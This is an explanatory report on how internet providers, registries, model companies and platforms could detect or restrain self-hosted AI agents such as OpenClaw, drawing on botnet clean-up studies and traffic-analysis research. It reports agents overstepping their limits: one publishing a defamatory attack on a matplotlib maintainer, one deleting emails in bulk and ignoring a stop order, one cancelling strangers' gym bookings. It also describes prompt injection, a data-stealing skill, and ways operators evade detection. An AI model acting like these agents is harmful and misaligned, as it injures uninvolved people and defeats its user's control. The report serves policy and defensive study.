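# Internet providers, browsers, app stores and package registries as control points for self-hosted AI agents

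## What self-hosted agents are and which companies they depend on

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as answering email, editing files or filling in web forms. Most people use hosted agents, whose controlling software runs on the computers of a company that can suspend a customer or withdraw the product. The controlling software of a self-hosted agent runs on a machine its user owns or rents, whether the model runs there too or on a company's servers. The person who sets up and runs a self-hosted agent is its operator. One reason to self-host is privacy. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* points out that a hosted agent passes files and prompts through servers the user does not control.

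Self-hosting also removes the company that would ordinarily switch off a misbehaving agent. The businesses left to intervene are those whose services the agent uses, such as internet providers, domain-name services and software registries. An intermediary here is a company or body whose service an agent must use but which neither wrote nor runs the agent. A chokepoint is an intermediary whose block is hard to avoid because so much activity must pass through it. Most intermediaries are not chokepoints, because an operator refused by one can go to a competitor.

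### OpenClaw

The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began in late 2025. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its earlier names through the project's code history. It started on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in January. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

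It spread very fast. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 145,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred the project by early February. A star is roughly a public bookmark. Willison put the number at 196,000 in mid-February, and UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* reports that it had reached 247,000 by March. Stars measure interest more than use. In mid-2026 the OpenClaw Foundation, the American non-profit that now looks after the project, reported 4.5 million new agents every week but gave no method for the count. The figure probably reflects installations or first starts, and it is not an estimate of how many agents are running.

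Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and still makes the main technical decisions for OpenClaw. Neither he nor the Foundation can remotely shut down installed copies. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code. According to the OpenClaw documentation, an installed copy by default contacts the Foundation only to check for a new version, and the operator can disable this check. All other traffic goes to the model providers and messaging services the operator has chosen.

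*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw into a gateway, a runtime, a tool layer, skills and stored state. The gateway is a single program that runs continuously on the operator's machine and connects to messaging apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and Signal. The operator gives the agent instructions by messaging it in one of these apps. When a message arrives, the runtime combines it with earlier conversation, relevant memories and a description of the available tools, and sends it all to a language model. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as to run a command, change a file or click a button in a browser. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished.

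The agent differs from a chatbot in two ways. Its memory is stored in ordinary text files on the operator's disk, so what it reads or records one day can affect what it does weeks later. It also acts without a prompt. By default, it reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything needs doing, according to UN University. Skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, are folders containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes code. Another text file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's personality, and the standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it.

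The default settings restrict who can give the agent orders. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. In container images, which are prepackaged copies often used on servers, the gateway instead listens for outside connections unless the operator changes the setting.

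The defaults are much looser about what the agent may do once it has an order. Sandboxing, which would confine its commands to a sealed-off part of the machine, is off, and a person doesn't have to approve each command. The OpenClaw audit guide describes full command execution as "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups". The maintainers also usually dismiss reports of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a web page or email, unless the attack also breaks one of OpenClaw's access, policy or sandbox controls. These choices are defensible for a personal tool whose owner accepts the risk, but they offer little protection to third parties affected by the agent's actions.

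### From installation to action

An operator might install OpenClaw on a laptop, connect it to a commercial model and tell it to take part in discussions on a public website. The recommended way to install it is to type one command, which downloads a script from openclaw.ai. OpenClaw's *Install* page also lists the package registry npm, the source code on GitHub and several container formats, as well as hosting firms such as DigitalOcean and Hetzner for people who would rather rent a server. Operators can therefore install the main program without an app store, though there are companion apps for phones and desktop computers.

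Before the laptop can contact any of these sites, a resolver has to translate the site's domain name into its numeric address. The internet provider then carries the traffic, nearly all of it encrypted. The operator may add skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, anyone with a sufficiently old GitHub account can publish there, and automated scans can hold a release back. From then on, the agent alternates between calling the model and acting on the web.

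| Step | Intermediary | What it sees | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the software | Project website, npm, GitHub, container registries | The version requested and the requesting address | To supply the software |
| Install a companion app | App store or operating-system maker | The app, its developer and often the user's store account | To list the app or let it run |
| Connect to the internet | Internet provider, or the hosting firm for a rented server | The customer's identity, the addresses contacted, timing and volume, and often the domain names; not encrypted content | To carry some or all of the traffic |
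| Look up a domain | Resolver; behind it, the companies that register and administer names | Resolver: the name and who asked for it, not the page. Registration companies: the domain's registrant | To answer the query, or to keep the name working |
| Give the agent orders | Messaging company | The account and the timing of messages; their text too, where the service lacks end-to-end encryption | To keep the account open |
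| Call the model | Model company (none for a local model) | The full prompt, including any memories, file contents and tool results in it; the paying customer | To answer, or to keep the account open |
| Install a skill | ClawHub or another registry | The skill, its publisher and the download | To host the skill or accept the publisher |
| Visit a web page | Browser maker; the website and its hosting firm | Browser maker: little, unless a safety check sends it the address. Website: the visitor's address, requests and any login | Browser: to open the page without a warning. Website: to serve the visitor |
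| Post or submit something | The platform that receives it | The content, the account and its history | To publish the post or keep the account |

The internet provider is harder for a self-hosted agent to avoid than the model company, but it sees much less of what the agent is doing. An agent can't affect the outside world without a connection, but the provider sees mostly encrypted traffic and would struggle to tell a harmful post from a harmless one. The model company can read the instructions and much of the material the agent is working on, so an operator who self-hosts for privacy but rents a commercial model has less privacy than it may seem. The operator can also divide the work among several model companies, or switch to a local model and use none of them. Skills are even easier to do without, since an agent can draft its own on request.

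A platform that receives an agent's posts, by contrast, sees only what happens on its own site, but the agent can't do harm there without going through the platform. GitHub was the platform in the best-documented case of a self-hosted agent harming a stranger.

### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, using its GitHub account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small performance improvement to the library. The task was labeled as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, closed the proposal.

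The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping in the title. It linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The post drew on research into Shambaugh and, by his account, included obvious fabrications. He saw it as an attempt to force the code into matplotlib by damaging his reputation. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

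The fullest record is Shambaugh's own series of posts on his website, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. With a reader's help, he collected the account's public activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. A person could not have kept that up alone. The attack appeared eight hours in, according to The Shamblog, and took only an hour or two, so the log is weaker evidence about the attack itself. Shambaugh acknowledged in a later interview, Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone might have steered the agent for part of the time.

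The operator eventually wrote to him anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect anyone else. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages five to ten words long, and when it reported comments on its code, usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only response to the complaints had been to tell the agent to act more professionally.

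The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator could not say when some of the more combative lines were added or whether the agent had added them itself.

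Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. He cites the speed of the work, the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's, and the apology, which does not fit a troll. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, since the operator is anonymous, could have sent orders at any point in the 59 hours, left the agent running for six days afterwards and may have invented the published configuration. He gives the remaining 5% to a human posing as an AI. These are the estimates of one man, who was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence against his own view at some length. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly behave this way, but noted that prompting one to do so would be trivial.

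The agent stopped only after its operator came forward. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account then went quiet. He does not describe any intervention by a model company, hosting firm or internet provider. GitHub hosted the code proposal, the account and the blog, so it could have removed all three, but Shambaugh had asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. No intermediary identified the operator, although some presumably held billing or login records.

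In The Shamblog, he calls for rules on identifying AI agents, on operators' liability and on tracing agents to their owners, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. He argues that restraint by the large AI companies will not be enough because open models already run on people's own computers. He also thinks it matters little whether the operator gave the order, since either way the result is harassment that takes little effort and can't be traced. That is fair from the victim's side, but the difference matters a good deal to a company deciding how to respond, because a warning might be enough to stop a careless operator, while a malicious one would respond by moving elsewhere.

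### Four ways an agent comes to do harm

Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to an agent from threats that act through it, and add that serious damage can occur without an attacker. To judge what an intermediary can do, it helps to also sort cases by who is at fault and what the operator wants.

An attacker may take over an agent. According to UN University, an OpenClaw flaw disclosed in January 2026 let any website steal the gateway's access credentials and run commands on the machine after a single click on a malicious link. Attackers can do something similar through prompt injection, which doesn't require a software flaw. In these cases the operator is a victim, like the owner of a computer infected with malware, and has good reason to cooperate with a provider that contacts them.

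A malicious component is harmful before any particular agent runs it. Security researchers at Cisco demonstrated a third-party skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge. Many agents download the same component from the same registry, so the registry can remove it for all future users, but this does not by itself remove copies already installed.

An operator may also intend harm and use the agent as a tool, which is Shambaugh's 20% scenario. In that case the software isn't faulty, and warning the operator achieves nothing. They will also switch to another model, host or domain when a provider refuses service, so only a chokepoint or a legal case against the operator is likely to stop them for long.

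Finally, an agent may do harm its operator did not intend. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, told hers to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. In August 2026 Willison quoted an agent that had found that a gym's booking system let it cancel other people's reservations. It did this to the first person on the waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth place to third.

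Jin and colleagues cite an audit in which every test with an ambiguous instruction ended in an unsafe action. The audit had only 34 cases across six categories, so few of them tested ambiguous instructions, but the result fits the incidents. This kind of harm is also the hardest for an outsider to catch. Yue's mail service received valid requests from an account its owner had connected, and there was no malware to detect or criminal server to block.

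## How internet providers dealt with botnets

A botnet is a set of computers that someone has infected with malware and controls together without their owners' consent. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic from thousands of connections at once (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack). Botnets are the closest precedent for a harmful agent on a home connection because in both cases the machine belongs to a private person, much of the damage falls on strangers, and the internet provider is the company that can match an IP address to a customer. The comparison is imperfect because people rarely know that they are hosting a bot, whereas an operator installs an agent on purpose.

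*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) sets out how a provider should detect infections, notify customers and help them clean up. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 6561, an advisory document rather than a standard. It recommends that providers protect customers' privacy and avoid blocking legitimate traffic while they look for bots. It excludes "good" bots, such as those that keep a chat channel or an online game running, because "there is no reason for a provider to monitor for their presence". An OpenClaw agent that answers its owner's email would be a good bot by this definition. A provider following RFC 6561 would therefore have grounds to act on harm an agent does, but not to monitor for agents in general.

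### From a reported address to a quarantined customer

Providers mostly learn about infections from outsiders. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure at a medium-sized European provider with several million home customers. The procedure starts with reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that gives network operators free daily lists of infected addresses on their own networks. Shadowserver finds many of these through sinkholes (servers that receive traffic meant for a botnet's command server) and honeypots (decoy devices that record break-in attempts).

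The provider looks up which customer was using each address and moves that customer's line into a walled garden, a restricted connection that stays in place until the customer deals with the problem. When the customer tries to open any web page, they see a notice instead, which explains the infection and gives advice on removing it. The provider also emails the customer the same text.

RFC 6561 describes strict walled gardens, which block everything except a short list of permitted sites, and leaky ones, which block only destinations the provider considers malicious. The European provider used a strict one with 41 permitted sites, including antivirus tools, Microsoft updates, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. A strict garden is harder to ignore, but it also cuts off everyone else in the household.

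Customers could get out of quarantine in three ways. They could fill in a form saying what they had done about the infection, which restored the connection at once. They could also ask the provider's staff to release them. After two quarantines within 30 days, the form no longer worked, so asking staff was the only quick way out. Otherwise, the provider released them automatically after 30 days. The provider could not check what customers wrote on the form, and learned that a clean-up had failed only if the customer appeared in a later report.

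About two-thirds of quarantined customers used the form to release themselves, yet roughly 70% of all those quarantined had removed the infection after the first time. Providers can trust customers this much because customers also want the infection gone. An operator who wanted to keep a harmful agent running could fill in the form twice and be back online within minutes each time.

The quarantine also covered fewer people than the provider's size suggests. The provider quarantined only home broadband customers of its main brand, never business or mobile customers, and sent customers of its budget brand only occasional emails. It also acted only on Shadowserver's lists. Researchers who monitored infections on its consumer network in 2017 and 2018 saw about 150 infected addresses a day, and Shadowserver picked up around a tenth of them.

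### What quarantine added against Mirai

*Let Me Out!* had no comparison group, so it could not show how many customers would have got rid of the infection anyway. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) did have one. It covered Mirai, a family of malware that appeared in 2016 and breaks into cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices by trying factory-set passwords. The researchers found that almost 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses they saw worldwide were on consumer broadband networks, so internet providers were the right companies to ask to clean up infections.

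They then followed 220 infected customers of a European provider. From June to October 2017, they observed 97 customers whom the provider quarantined in its usual way. From November 2017 to April 2018, they ran a randomized trial with the other 123. Of these, 40 went into the walled garden with a clearer notice, 40 received only an email, and 43 heard nothing for 14 days, after which the provider quarantined any who were still on Shadowserver's lists. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai appeared in the 21 days after the 14-day period. For comparison, they tracked infections among the provider's business and budget-brand customers, who received no notices about infected devices.

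| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: quarantine with clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Trial: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Trial: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Observed: quarantine with usual notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Observed: budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Observed: business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

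In the trial, 92% of infections disappeared among quarantined customers, but so did 74% in the group that received no notice, so the 92% figure overstates quarantine's effect. Quarantine added 18 percentage points, or about one extra clean customer for every five or six quarantined. It cut the share still infected after two weeks from 26% to 8% and shortened the median infection by 40 hours. The groups were small, so the size of the gain is uncertain, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 3 to 33 percentage points. Email made no measurable difference. In later interviews, only 8 of 16 customers from the email group remembered the message.

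Many infections disappeared on their own partly because Mirai usually runs only in a device's memory, so switching the device off removes it. Over a third of the infections in the no-notice group disappeared within an hour. But the devices should have been reinfected, since a restart does not change the password. When the researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online, most were reinfected within an hour, and a router was reinfected in less than two minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the observed group had another infection in the following five months, which Çetin and colleagues could not explain.

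Customers often misunderstood the problem. Around a third of those in quarantine reported running a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% unplugged a device, which works even if the customer doesn't understand why.

Unplugging the computer would also stop an agent. But hijacked agents would probably not recover on their own as often as devices infected with Mirai did, because an agent's instruction and memory files survive a restart. If an attacker had tampered with those files, the agent could resume the same behavior when the operator turned the computer back on. Quarantine might therefore make a bigger difference for hijacked agents than it did for Mirai, but customers would have a harder time with the clean-up.

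### Vulnerable devices that worked as their owners wanted

A badly configured agent resembles a service left open to the internet more than a malware infection. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied 1,688 home customers with this kind of problem. Most had devices that answered multicast DNS queries from anyone on the internet. Equipment on a home network uses these queries to find other equipment. The rest were running DNS resolvers open to the public. Attackers can send either kind of device a small query with the victim's address forged as the return address, so that the device sends a much larger answer to the victim. The device's owner usually suffers no harm and notices nothing.

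The European provider in the study handled these cases one day a week. It quarantined customers in whatever space was left in its walled garden, which held 100 customers. When the garden was full, it sent emails instead, and when staff ran out of time for emails, it did nothing. The treatment each customer received was therefore close to random. The researchers counted a device as fixed if it was absent from Shadowserver's scans throughout January 2018. By that measure, 87% of customers who were only quarantined fixed the problem, compared with 75% of those who were only emailed and 53% of those who were not notified.

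The 53% fix rate for the group without notices is too high, because almost 30% of the devices in that group appeared in the scans only once and the method counted each of them as fixed. Some may have been, for example, laptops briefly brought to a friend's house. Without these devices, the rate falls to roughly a third, so both kinds of notice probably achieved more than the raw figures suggest. Email worked here although it had failed against Mirai, possibly because an open service stays open until somebody changes a setting, so a message can make more difference. Quarantine still beat email by 12 points, but the researchers left open whether that was worth the extra cost and annoyance.

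The most relevant result for agents is that 16% of the notified customers would not change their set-up. They wanted to play games with friends, reach their files from elsewhere or watch their security cameras while out, and the recommended fix would have prevented this. One had paid a technician to configure his modem that way. Others asked why the provider's own modems offered the settings if they were dangerous. Customers who had not acted after one quarantine were also less likely to fix the problem after another. Someone who has deliberately opened an agent to the internet to use it from a phone is in much the same position, and the share of operators who refuse could easily be higher than 16%.

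### National clean-up centers and Conficker

Several governments and industry associations tried to extend this work from single providers to whole countries by setting up national anti-botnet centers. These centers typically collect reports of infected machines, pass them to providers, and offer the public removal tools, a website and sometimes a call center. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested whether the centers made a difference by studying Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008.

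Conficker was well suited to measuring cleanup because its makers lost control of it early. A group of companies and researchers took over the domain names that infected computers used to get instructions, so the computers contacted servers run by the defenders, called sinkholes, instead. From then on, changes in the number of infected computers mostly reflected people cleaning or replacing their machines. Nearly a million were still infected six years later.

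The researchers used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. They could not simply count addresses, because some providers give a customer a new one every day and a single computer then looks like many. They took the average number of addresses per hour and divided it by each country's number of broadband subscribers. In every country the botnet grew, levelled off and then shrank by a fairly steady proportion each week. They described the decline with the formula

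N(t) = H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the weekly rate of decay. The median γ was 0.009. After 52 weeks, the share of machines still infected is e^(−0.009 × 52) = e^(−0.468), or about 0.63, so the botnet had shrunk by 37%. Multiplying 0.9% by 52 would give 47%, which is too much, because each week's loss comes out of a smaller remainder. At this pace, it takes about 77 weeks to halve the number of infections. The slowest countries managed a fall of about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%.

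Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had active cleanup programs by late 2011, and Finland had run a similar arrangement since 2005. These countries did not clean up Conficker infections visibly faster than others. A statistical test comparing decay rates in countries with and without such programs gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. A country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy seemed to matter more. Together they explained 78% of the variation in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. In many countries, people replaced those versions faster than Conficker disappeared, so the owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to upgrade.

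With so few countries running programs, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Germany's center also opened only in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker was over. Participants in the German and Dutch programs told Asghari and colleagues that they had passed the Conficker data to providers. The providers may not have acted on it because no one controlled the botnet anymore. That would have been a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data.

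This result is compatible with the Mirai trial. A center can hand over a list of addresses, but customers clean up when their own provider makes them, and a provider that only sends emails may achieve very little. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) tracked Mirai and its variants at 342 broadband providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. They found that providers with similar numbers of subscribers could differ a thousandfold in infections.

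The researchers also compared two measures a provider might take, closing vulnerable ports and cleaning up malware in general. Many providers had reduced the number of customers with open ports (numbered entry points for particular kinds of traffic) that Mirai uses to spread, but this had no significant effect on infections. General clean-up seemed to help. The quarter of providers that had reduced other malware on household devices the most had 48% fewer Mirai infections relative to their size than the quarter that had reduced it the least. For ordinary computer malware, the gap was 29%. The study could not separate the effect of providers' efforts from that of their customers' efforts, and well-run providers may have more careful customers to begin with. Still, the results suggest that a competent abuse department helps more than a technical block designed for one threat, and the same is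 probably true for AI agents.

### Why few providers do it

Only a fraction of providers had a walled garden at the time of the Mirai trial, mostly for financial reasons. The provider pays for the system and the staff, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. In the trial and the observation before it, about half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email. Of the 137 quarantined customers, 22 said they could not work and 6 threatened to cancel. The angriest included people running small businesses on a household subscription. Customers are expensive to replace when nearly everyone already has a provider, so a company that quarantines conscientiously may be worse off than a competitor that does nothing. Çetin and colleagues suggested that governments might have to make providers legally responsible to some degree.

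In telephone interviews, 17 of 76 customers said they were satisfied with how the provider had handled the matter, and 9 were dissatisfied or angry.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The same problem returned on a larger scale with Aisuru and Kimwolf, two botnets of household devices, including cheap Android boxes bought to watch television without paying. In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity, the website of security journalist Brian Krebs, withstood a brief DDoS attack of more than 6.3 terabits per second, close to the largest on record at the time. By October, Aisuru's controllers had moved into the less conspicuous business of renting out hundreds of thousands of infected devices as residential proxies, which pass on customers' traffic so that it seems to come from ordinary households. Experts told Krebs that these proxies were fueling large-scale data collection for AI projects.

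In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, a January 2026 post to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), Smith (2026) asked other network engineers to help small providers like his own stop the botnet's traffic. Benjamin Hatton, also at a small provider, replied that he most needed coverage in the mainstream press. When he told customers that their streaming box was using up their whole connection, they answered that they had bought it at Walmart or Amazon, or that he was trying to sell them cable television. Large American networks faced similar resistance. Tim Burke had seen owners of these boxes advise each other to turn off Comcast's and AT&T's security services when these raised an alarm.

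The engineers disagreed about who should pay. Mel Beckman argued that a provider is responsible for harmful traffic leaving its network and should buy a commercial filtering service as a cost of doing business. But he held that the infected devices were the customers' problem, and compared a provider to a taxi driver whose passenger has food poisoning from a restaurant. Mike Simpson called this victim blaming. He argued that the job falls to the provider, which feels the effects, because customers hardly notice the damage and can't be expected to know which devices are safe to plug in.

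Simpson's point about incentives is persuasive, but even a willing provider can struggle to identify and clean an infected device. Jon Lewis, an engineer at the provider Blue Stream Fiber, had tried to trace one infection inside a customer's home. He found a hardware address registered to a Chinese company he had never heard of, but could not tell what the device was. Even if the customer found it, he saw no practical way for them to clean a television box or thermostat and keep it clean. His company was testing a list of known command servers, which it could use to cut infected devices off from their controllers and to identify the customers who had them. Lewis found the list helpful but incomplete.

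Participants also disagreed about whether providers can detect bots. Beckman maintained that a provider cannot recognize the attack traffic, because each household's requests look like normal web requests. William Herrin replied that a defender needs to catch a bot only once and does not have to recognize everything it does. Suresh Ramasubramanian proposed combining outside reports with walled gardens, and Barry Greene urged every provider to subscribe to Shadowserver's daily lists. This is essentially the procedure from the European studies, and engineers were still having to recommend it to each other in 2026. Only about fifteen people took part, so their views may not represent the industry.

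### Could providers do the same for agents?

Most simply, providers could warn customers whose agents are open to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 installations with an exposed gateway on 31 January 2026, though most still required an access token. A scanning organization could report these addresses to providers, as Shadowserver does with open resolvers, and the providers could later check whether customers had closed the gateways.

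A brief search turned up no internet provider that has notified customers about exposed agents, though a provider could do so without announcing it. Reporting of exposed agents may be developing. In November 2026 Shadowserver announced in its *News & Insights* that it was scanning daily for exposed copies of 15 AI attack frameworks, tools that let language-model agents find and break into vulnerable systems with little human involvement. The same kind of scan would also find exposed personal assistants.

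However, home internet providers would have few exposed agents to report on. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, an analysis by the security company Hunt.io of installations with a serious known flaw, found 98.6% of them on commercial hosting and cloud networks and only 20 on the networks of internet providers. For most of these agents, the company that could send a warning is the one renting out the server. Such scans miss agents that run behind a home router, so the figures do not mean that few people run OpenClaw at home.

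Quarantine is harder to adapt to agents than a warning is. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, requires that the conditions for entering and leaving a walled garden be clear to the subscriber. A subscriber with malware has to remove it. A subscriber with an exposed gateway could be required to close it, and one whose agent has been taken over by an attacker could be required to reinstall it and change the passwords. It is much less clear what subscribers should have to do to get their connection back if their agent published an insulting article. They could also switch to a phone's mobile connection during the quarantine, and at the European provider mobile customers were exempt from quarantine.

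The process also depends on somebody reporting an internet address. Sinkholes and scans produce addresses automatically, but the victim of an agent on a public platform usually sees only an account name. Scott Shambaugh could not have told a provider which connection MJ Rathbun was using. GitHub could presumably have looked up the address, but if the operator was using a residential proxy, it would have belonged to an uninvolved household, and a provider acting on it would have quarantined that household.

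## What network traffic and internet scans reveal about an agent

A provider that waits for reports will miss an agent whose victims know only its account name. It could instead look for agents in its customers' traffic. Outside organizations can search the public internet for agents that answer when contacted. Both methods find some agents but reveal little about whether an agent is doing harm.

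### What the provider can see

Nearly all web traffic, including an agent's calls to a model, now uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses. The internet provider can't read the prompt, the reply or the text of a web page. It can see the numeric address the agent connects to, and the time, size and direction of every packet, the small unit in which data travels. It can often see the server's name too. One numeric address may serve thousands of websites, so a program has to specify which one it is contacting, and ordinary TLS sends that name in the first message, before encryption starts.

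If a household runs OpenClaw with a commercial model, its internet provider would see repeated connections to the model company, with data going out for each prompt and a stream of data coming back. It would also see connections to the sites the agent visits, but these would be mixed with the rest of the household's traffic because devices behind a home router usually share one public address. If the household uses a local model instead, there would be no connections to the model company.

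Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name. The program looks up a public key that the site published in the domain name system and uses it to encrypt the name, so the provider sees only a generic name belonging to the hosting company. The technique became a published internet standard, RFC 9849, in March 2026, and researchers are already working on ways around it. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), for example, proposes a method for classifying encrypted traffic that adapts to the loss of this information.

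Firefox and Chrome have supported Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) since 2023, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, offers it to its customers. It is unclear how much traffic used it by late 2026. ECH works only if both the program and the server support it, so browser support matters little for an agent that calls its model through a programming library.

ECH doesn't hide the numeric address, which is sometimes enough to identify a site. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that chatgpt.com kept to a limited set of addresses for hours at a time, so an observer could recognize it without seeing the name. A site that shares its address with thousands of others is harder to identify this way. The provider may also learn site names from customers' domain lookups, unless the customers encrypt those too.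 An operator can hide all of this with a virtual private network (VPN). The provider then sees only a single encrypted connection to the VPN company.

### Why Mirai was easier to recognize

Mirai, the malware that spread through cameras and routers, could be recognized by its connection requests, which encryption did not hide. It sent these requests to random addresses to find new victims. Each request carries a sequence number, which a normal computer picks more or less at random from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values. Early versions of Mirai used the destination address instead, which is also a 32-bit number. This probably let the malware check each reply against the address it came from, without keeping a list of the addresses it had tried.

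The shortcut also made every probe recognizable. A normal request has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching, so a defender would expect about 0.23 false matches in a billion normal requests. Two matching probes from one address almost certainly came from the malware. Anyone with Mirai's source code could have removed the shortcut, but until then defenders could use it to identify the malware, since no household had a legitimate reason to send such packets.

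An agent's call to a model has no comparable mark, unless the agent identifies itself under one of the schemes now in development. OpenClaw sends the same kind of request as a translation tool or a coding assistant. The first TLS message lists the encryption methods a program supports, and techniques called JA3 and JA4 turn such details into a short fingerprint. But according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, these fingerprints identify only the software library that opened the connection. Many unrelated programs use the same library.

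Software on the computer itself can detect agents better. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests watching for a program that looks up a model company's address and then opens a command shell, which would be unusual for most programs. An employer can collect the necessary logs from its own machines, but an internet provider doesn't have them. Even with these logs, the employer would miss agents inside virtual machines and containers.

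OpenClaw runs through a checklist every 30 minutes, which might help an internet provider detect it. A household that contacts a model company every half hour throughout the night is probably running some kind of agent. But an assistant that just checks its owner's calendar could produce the same pattern, and an operator who wanted to avoid notice could change the interval.

### Recognizing agents from timing and packet size

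Packet sizes and timing can reveal a lot about AI traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they produce it, so the size of each packet can indicate the length of a word or part of a word. In an attack summarized in *Detecting Shadow AI*, researchers used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and work out the topic of 53%. Large services have since started grouping the pieces and padding the packets to standard sizes, which Zhang and colleagues consider largely effective against this kind of attack.

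Padding does not hide the timing of an agent's work, however. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary, while generating an image produces a pause and then a large transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained a system called AgentPrint to recognize 50 agents from such patterns. It named the right agent 86.7% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of an agent's sessions that the system finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. AgentPrint also correctly identified the kind of activity, out of five, 94.1% of the time. When the test included agents it had not been trained to recognize, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80.

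The test conditions made AgentPrint's task easier than an internet provider's would be. AgentPrint analyzed traffic between users' browsers and the AI companies that hosted the agents. A provider watching a self-hosted agent would instead see traffic between the agent, its model and the websites it visits. AgentPrint also assumed that each user dealt with one agent at a time and did no unrelated browsing, and that the observer could tell when a conversation began.

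Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, came closer to the self-hosted case by recording traffic between agents and the models they called. Using 60,000 exchanges, they first tested whether a classifier could identify which of ten models had produced an exchange. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for the individual models, was 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. They then gave teams of two to five agents ten kinds of work, such as fixing bugs and analyzing contracts. The classifier identified the kind of work with up to 90.7% accuracy. When it could see only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized.

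These results weakened when conditions changed. Rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. A classifier tested on teams organized the same way as those it was trained on was right 83% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 52% on teams organized differently. The models were fairly small open ones running on the researchers' own server, and the classifier was given the start and end of each exchange. A home connection on which several people are watching videos would be a much harder test.

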